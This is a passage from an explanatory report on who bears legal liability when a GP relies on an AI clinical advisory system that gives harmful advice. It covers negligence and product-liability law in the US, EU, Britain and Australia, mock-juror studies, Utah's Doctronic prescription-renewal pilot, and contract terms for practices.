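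The patient could bring claims against the GP, the practice, the developer, the supplier of the language model and the rheumatologist. She would normally have to prove negligence in a claim against the doctors or the practice, but in a claim against the companies she might instead prove that their product was defective.

### The GP

To win a negligence claim under American law, the farmer must show that the GP owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her injury, and that she suffered a loss. The duty is clear because she was the GP's patient. To decide whether the GP breached it, a court compares the GP with similar doctors. The American Law Institute's 2024 restatement of malpractice law defines reasonable care as what similar providers regard as competent in similar circumstances, so a GP is not held to a rheumatologist's standard. Some courts also take limited resources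 into account, as the Mississippi Supreme Court did in *Hall v. Hilbun* (1985).

This helps the GP less than it might seem to. The farmer's expert witness could be another rural GP, who would probably testify that a doctor who sees fever with low platelets in June should ask about ticks and start doxycycline early. A locum is expected to know the common dangers of the district. The GP can reply that lupus was plausible, that waiting also carried a risk, and that he tried to get a second opinion.

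It is unclear how much the AI's advice would add to that defence. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says the courts have not settled whether the company behind a medical AI bears a doctor's responsibility, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". Mello and Neel Guha (2024) searched American court records for injuries linked to software and found 51 relevant cases, few of which involved AI. The Federation of State Medical Boards says in its 2024 guidance that a doctor who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. A court would therefore probably treat the advice as one of the circumstances and not as an excuse.

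Causation may be harder to prove than breach. If experts can estimate the risk of grave harm with and without the error, then:

probability that the error caused the harm = (risk with the error − risk without it) / risk with the error

Suppose 5% of patients like the farmer suffer permanent damage despite prompt antibiotics, and 15% do when a doctor gives steroids instead. The probability that the wrong treatment caused her damage is then 67%, which passes the usual test of "more likely than not". If the risk rises only from 5% to 8%, the probability is 38% and her claim fails. Some American states would then compensate her for the lost chance of a better outcome, which here is three percentage points, or $90,000 of her $3 million. The highest courts of Britain, in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), and Australia, in *Tabet v Gett* (2010), refused to award such compensation. Good figures for ehrlichiosis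 treated with steroids are scarce, so the experts would probably disagree about both risks.

The GP's best evidence is a record made at the time. In a white paper for the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, Catherman (2025) reports that Peter Kolbert, who manages claims at Healthcare Risk Advisors, advises clinicians to document everything they do. Useful entries here would be the GP's own first view, the exact advice, the unanswered call to the hospital and the reason for starting steroids that night. The same record can also hurt the GP. If he first wrote "infection? ask about ticks" and then dropped the idea without a reason, the farmer's lawyer will read that entry to the jury.

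### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) suggests how a jury might react when a doctor receives treatment advice from an AI and the patient is harmed. In the experiment, 2,000 American adults each read one of four versions of such a case. When the AI had advised standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI had advised unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not protect the doctor in the same way.

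In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) gave 1,334 American adults the story of a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The radiologist made the same error in every version, and only the AI's finding changed.

| What participants read | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
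|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

A radiologist who overruled a correct AI did much worse than one who had no AI. Making the same mistake as the AI gave the radiologist little protection, since chance could explain the small differences between the first two rows. Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms clearly helped the radiologist in the brain bleed case, but in the lung cancer case the effect was small enough to be chance.

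These results give a GP who wants to avoid blame a reason to follow the AI, even when his own judgement is better. They also give a practice a reason to keep a record of the developer's error rates, because a GP who rejects good advice can then show why rejecting it seemed sensible. But the participants each read a short written scenario on their own. A real jury hears experts and a judge's instructions and debates the verdict, and most claims settle before reaching a jury. Neither experiment tested a GP who asked the AI because he did not know the field, and jurors might be more or less forgiving of him.

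### The practice or health authority

An employer is usually liable for its employees' negligence even when it is not at fault itself, a rule called vicarious liability. A locum may be an independent contractor, in which case the practice would argue that the rule does not apply. The farmer can reply that she sought care from the practice rather than from the locum personally, and reasonably took him for one of its doctors.

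She can also claim that the practice itself was careless. Suppose both the developer's instructions and the practice's own list of accepted questions exclude acute fever, but nobody showed the locum the list. The farmer would need an expert to say that a competent practice briefs its locums on such limits, and she would have to show that the locum would have acted differently if he had known about them. The practice can defend itself by showing that it tested the system, restricted its use and trained its staff. Its evidence would be the test results, the induction record and the minutes of the decision to buy, since a sales brochure alone would carry little weight in court.

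A court might expect more testing from a health authority that chose the system for 50 practices, because its decision was larger and it had more means to investigate the system. However, American public bodies often have legal immunity or a cap on the damages they must pay. At community health centres covered by the Federal Tort Claims Act, a patient sues the United States instead of the doctor, who then needs no malpractice insurance for that work.

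### The developer

The farmer could try to prove that the developer was negligent, that the AI's design was defective or that its warnings were inadequate. American courts have long resisted treating advice as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. The court remarked that software that fails to work as designed might be a product.

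Two recent US decisions have allowed claims against software companies to proceed. *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022) concerned hospital software that delayed a doctor's order for continuous oxygen monitoring until the next morning, and a patient suffered brain damage. A federal appeals court let her family's claim against the software company proceed. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which followed a teenager's suicide, a Florida judge allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company over defects in the app, but not over the ideas it expressed. The parties settled in 2026, so no appeals court ruled on that distinction.

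The farmer's claim fits that distinction quite well. She can argue that a system for feverish patients which has no way to take in a tick bite has a design fault, whatever words it uses. The developer has several replies:

- The instructions excluded acute fever. Under the "learned intermediary" rule, a maker can often discharge its duty to warn by warning the doctor. The farmer would answer that a line in a manual is a poor warning when the screen accepts the question.
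- The GP made the decision. This is a weaker defence for a virtual specialist than for most software, because the developer sells it to GPs on the ground that they need help with such decisions.
- The GP would have made the same mistake alone. That is a serious point, since the Spanish doctors in the copilot simulation often reached the AI's wrong answer without seeing it. The GP's recorded first view is the best evidence on either side.

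*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) largely shields devices from such claims if they have passed premarket approval, FDA's most demanding review. Devices cleared through the ordinary route mostly lack this protection, and software that the developer classed as a non-device has no approval to rely on. To prove the defect, the farmer needs the developer's design files, its list of test cases and the earlier complaints it received. An email from six months before warning of "lupus mimics" would probably decide the case.

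The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) will soon improve the position of a patient harmed by software. It expressly treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The patient must prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and if the developer refuses, the court presumes that the software was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient has shown that it is likely. A mistake by the GP doesn't reduce the developer's liability to the patient, and no contract can exclude that liability.

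The directive's recitals still keep mere information outside the definition of a product. The EU's highest court drew that line in *Krone* (2021), a case about a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The virtual rheumatologist is a poor match for the column because it works out an answer for one patient. A lawyer for the developer might still compare the two, and no court has yet ruled on that comparison under the new directive.

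Member states have until the same date to put the directive into national law. The German government adopted its bill in December 2025. If a country is late, the farmer cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, although judges must interpret existing national law consistently with the directive where they can. Systems sold before that date stay under the 1985 rules unless a later update changes them substantially. National negligence law still governs claims against the GP. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

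### The supplier of the language model

The supplier made a component, and under the EU directive the maker of a defective component is liable together with the maker of the finished product if the component made the product defective. American law is similar, and also applies to a supplier that took a substantial part in fitting the component into a product that proved defective. In *Garcia*, the judge let a claim go forward against Google as an alleged component supplier.

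The farmer must therefore show what the language model did. If it only put the fitted model's answer into sentences, the supplier has a complete defence. If the GP's note mentioned a tick and the language model left it out of the summary, the supplier could be liable, though it will argue that the developer chose the instructions, skipped the tests and could have used another model. It may also point to its terms of use, such as OpenAI's, which forbid customers to provide tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Those terms bind the developer, not the farmer, but they help show that the supplier did not intend unsupervised use.

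The decisive evidence is a log of what each component received and produced. If a practice logs only the final advice, neither it nor the farmer can tell whether a component was faulty or the components were put together badly.

### The specialist whose judgement was copied

The system used the rheumatologist's judgement, but she never saw the farmer and does not know the farmer exists. The screen may still have shown the rheumatologist's name and hospital, and the locum may have started steroids because he trusted them.

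An ordinary malpractice claim against her would probably fail in many states because it requires a doctor-patient relationship. In American courts, this requirement has protected specialists who give informal advice. In *Reynolds v. Decatur Memorial Hospital* (1996), an Illinois court found that a neurosurgeon who had discussed an injured child with the treating doctor by telephone owed the child no duty.

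The Minnesota Supreme Court took a different view in *Warren v. Dinter* (2019). A nurse practitioner thought a patient needed to be admitted to hospital and phoned the hospital's doctor, who by the nurse's account said no. The patient died of sepsis three days later. The court held that a doctor can owe a duty of care without a doctor–patient relationship if the doctor could foresee that somebody would rely on the advice and that a mistake would harm the patient. It stressed that the doctor was deciding on an admission, which distinguished the call from an informal chat between colleagues.

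A rheumatologist who sells her judgement to rural practices can certainly foresee that they will rely on it. But unlike the doctor in *Warren*, she could not hear about a particular patient or ask another question.

| | Informal call | eConsult | Copied judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the specialist knows about the farmer | What the GP says in a few minutes | The written question and the record | Nothing |
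| Chance to ask about ticks | Immediate | Possible if the service allows replies | Only when the developer interviewed her |
| Chance to correct the advice | She can ring back | She can write again | She must persuade the developer to change the system |
| Record of what she advised | Often none | Her full reply | Her answers to invented patients, and an output she never read |
| Duty to the patient in American law | Usually none, but it varies by state | More likely, because she gives an opinion on a named patient's record | Unsettled |

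An eConsult specialist who overlooked the low platelets in the farmer's record would have made a mistake in assessing the farmer, but the rheumatologist whom the system copies may have made no mistake. If she told the developer that she sees patients after a GP has ruled out infection, and the developer sold the system for undiagnosed fever, then the developer caused the error.

The farmer has a better argument if the rheumatologist promoted the product. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped in shoes that carried the Good Housekeeping seal, and a California court allowed her to sue the magazine's publisher for endorsing them carelessly. A specialist who lets a company advertise that GPs can "ask" her about lupus, without checking how the product handles feverish patients, has also endorsed something she did not examine. The farmer would have to prove that the endorsement was careless,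 that the GP relied on it, and that he would otherwise have acted differently. The rheumatologist could defend herself with her contract, her answers to the invented cases, and any written warning about the system's limits. A public warning like Caroline Collins's, that her GLP-1 twin should not replace a clinician, would help.

One reason to hold the specialist responsible is that she may earn a fee on every question. Another is that nobody is better placed to notice that the system omits something she always asks. But full liability would be far out of proportion to her control, and few careful specialists would take part on those terms. If 500 practices each asked 20 lupus questions a year, the system would give 10,000 answers in her name. Answering them herself would take 2,500 hours at Ontario's median time for an eConsult. Her malpractice insurer set its price for the patients in her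 clinic and may not cover patients elsewhere.

The fairest way to divide responsibility is by what the expert controlled. She should answer for giving careless judgements, for approving a false description of what the system can do, and for staying silent after she learns of a dangerous fault. The developer should answer for everything it did with her judgements afterwards, and should insure her against any resulting claims. If the developer wants to use her name, she needs the right to see error reports and to withdraw her name.

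### The same case in Britain and Australia

A British court would ask whether a responsible body of GPs would have acted as the locum did (*Bolam*, 1957) and whether their view withstands logical analysis (*Bolitho*, 1997). The General Medical Council says doctors remain responsible for the decisions they take when they use AI. In England, the state-run Clinical Negligence Scheme for General Practice covers NHS work by GPs and their staff, including locums, so it would pay the farmer if she proved negligence. It does not cover private work or a disciplinary case against the GP.

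Product liability claims are less certain in Britain than in the EU. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes liability for defective goods without proof of fault, but Parliament wrote it before software was supplied online, and it is doubtful whether a purely online system counts as goods. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, began reviewing the Act in 2025.

Australia's consumer law counts computer software as goods, so the farmer could argue under that law that the system had a safety defect. In New South Wales and several other states, a GP who is sued has a defence if they acted in a way their peers widely accept as competent. Ahpra, which registers health practitioners, tells them that they remain responsible for safe care whatever technology they use. Australian doctors must carry indemnity insurance to practise, but whether a policy covers a particular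 use of AI depends on its wording, so the lead needs the insurer's answer in writing.

### Utah's arrangement with Doctronic

Utah lets an AI company, Doctronic, take on part of a doctor's work and asks it to carry insurance. Since January 2026, Utah residents have been able to ask Doctronic's AI to renew existing prescriptions, but it may not start a drug or change a dose. The approved list of roughly 190 drugs includes prednisone, so the service could in principle renew the farmer's steroids but not start them.

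In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, the state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules for 12 months. Patients kept every legal remedy against Doctronic. The company promised to protect the two state offices from claims, and under the Utah Code's *Regulatory mitigation agreements*, the state is not responsible for losses arising from a company's participation. An injured patient would therefore have to seek a remedy from Doctronic and its doctors.

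How far those doctors are accountable is less clear. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every refill goes out under a human physician's licence, which puts "an accountable practitioner behind every order". But under the agreement, the licensing division will not discipline a doctor who was only the named prescriber for a renewal and had no direct contact with the patient. The patient can still sue that doctor. As with the copied rheumatologist, the doctor's name reassures people about a decision the doctor may never have considered.

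Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy that covers the AI (Fortune, 2026). According to the state's FAQ, companies in every pilot must carry insurance for AI-related harm or self-insure, and may not broadly disclaim liability in their user terms. However, the numbered sections of Doctronic's own agreement require only adequate "financial resources", not insurance. Anyone relying on this cover should ask to see the policy.

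Doctors objected soon after the launch. In Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026), Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs the state's medical licensing board, asks who is liable if a refill causes harm. Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Smith was worried about blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient has since developed a stomach ulcer, and that he and his colleagues learned of the programme from the news. In a letter of 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members called for the programme's suspension and complained that they had heard about the agreement only afterwards (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026).

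The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) notes that a physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. In later phases, doctors would review renewals only after they were issued, and eventually only a sample of them. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. According to Perrone, doctors were still reviewing every refill in July.

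The state tightened one requirement. Doctronic could originally have left the first phase after 250 patients in total, little more than one for each drug on the list. It now needs 250 prescriptions within each group of medications, as well as the office's approval. The state also removed two drugs from the list, one of them for irregular heartbeats. The initial term ends in October 2026, and the office has to decide on any extension.

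Utah announced three more clinical pilots that month, including one in which an AI will prescribe new acne treatments. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) notes that these agreements also do not shield companies from liability or change the professional standard of care. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that the agreement with another prescription company, August AI, has "clearer liability provisions", which suggests that the state thought its earlier provisions could be improved.

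No publicly known claim has tested the insurance. As long as a doctor approves every renewal, a harmed patient can also sue the doctor, so the harder question of who is liable when the AI acts alone will arise only in the later phases.

### Who should bear the cost

Four arrangements are possible. The locum's case is a hard test for each because he did not know enough to judge the diagnosis, and he tried and failed to get another opinion.

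Making the GP fully liable is simple, and it gives GPs a reason to check what they can. This works for facts the locum should have gathered, such as whether the farmer had been near ticks. But it does nothing to improve the system, because the developer loses no money when the system fails. The patient may also not be fully compensated, since many American doctors are insured for $1 million per claim, a third of the farmer's loss. A locum who bears the whole risk might sensibly stop using the system, even for questions where it would help.

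Under a second arrangement, the developer answers for harm whenever its system works autonomously. The American Medical Association has argued since 2019 that developers of autonomous clinical AI are best placed to manage this liability and should insure against it. Digital Diagnostics, which sells a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the image, accepts liability for its performance. A virtual specialist falls outside this rule if "autonomous" means no doctor is involved. But a doctor who cannot evaluate the advice adds little protection beyond checking the facts. A better rule would make the developer responsible for specialist reasoning within the declared use, and make the GP responsible for getting the facts right and staying within that use. In the farmer's case they would share the loss, because the GP asked an excluded question and the software accepted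 it.

Shared liability can leave a patient without full compensation. Suppose a jury awards the farmer $3 million and puts 60% of the blame on the GP and 40% on the developer, in a state where each pays only its own share. The GP owes $1.8 million, of which his insurer pays $1 million. If the developer has gone out of business without insurance, the farmer receives only that $1 million, unless the GP can pay the remaining $800,000 of his share himself.

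Insurance bought by the developer, as in Utah, closes that gap, though the farmer must still prove her case. The premium would also reflect the risk of injury. If one answer in 500,000 led to a $3 million injury, the expected cost would be $6 per answer, or $3,120 a year for the invented practice's 520 questions. At one in 50,000, it would be $60 per answer, more than Ontario's median price for a human eConsult. Insurers can't yet tell these rates apart. Even 50,000 answers without a grave injury would be compatible with a true rate of about one in 17,000. Early premiums will therefore be largely guesswork, and insurers may protect themselves with low coverage limits and extensive exclusions.

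A no-fault fund would pay the farmer without a finding of blame. New Zealand has such a scheme for treatment injuries, which covers equipment failures and largely bars patients from suing for compensation. A similar fund would spare the locum a lawsuit over advice he could not judge, and doctors may report errors more readily when they do not risk being sued. But the farmer would still have to prove causation. Under rules like New Zealand's, which exclude harm wholly or substantially due to the underlying illness, officials might attribute the harm to the infection. A fund would also weaken the developer's reason to improve its system, unless the developer's contributions rose with the harm the system caused.

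For this GP, developer liability backed by compulsory insurance is the best of the four. It compensates the patient, leaves the GP responsible for what he could check, and puts the cost of faulty reasoning on the company that can correct it. A small practice can get much of the same result by contract, without a change in the law.

### Terms to settle in writing

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses. Many software contracts run the wrong way, with the customer indemnifying the supplier, or cap the supplier's liability at a year's fees. The lead should have a lawyer check the contract and settle these points before any GP uses the system on a patient:

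- The developer indemnifies the practice and its doctors, including locums, for harm caused by wrong or missing advice within the declared use. No cap applies to injury or death, or the cap at least matches the insurance.
- The declared use names GPs as users and lists the excluded questions. The software itself blocks or flags those questions, and the contract says who pays if it fails to.
- The developer supplies the full insurance policy, with its limits and exclusions, and not just a certificate. Many policies pay only for claims made while they are in force, so the contract also requires cover for claims that arrive after the developer stops trading or the practice stops using the system.
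- The practice's own insurer or state scheme confirms in writing that it covers this system and this use, including cases in which a doctor follows its advice and cases in which a doctor rejects it.
- The developer identifies the supplier of the underlying model, passes on any restrictions in that supplier's terms, and remains liable to the practice for the supplier's faults.
- If the product carries a specialist's name, the developer states which judgements she gave, when she last reviewed the system, and whether she has agreed to how it describes her role. It also says whether a GP can actually reach her.
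- Both sides keep their logs for as long as a patient can sue, which for a child may be many years, and hand them over promptly after an injury.
- The developer tells every practice about a serious fault within a fixed number of days and does not require confidentiality about harm to patients.
- The contract names the outside contact for doubtful advice and covers Friday evenings.
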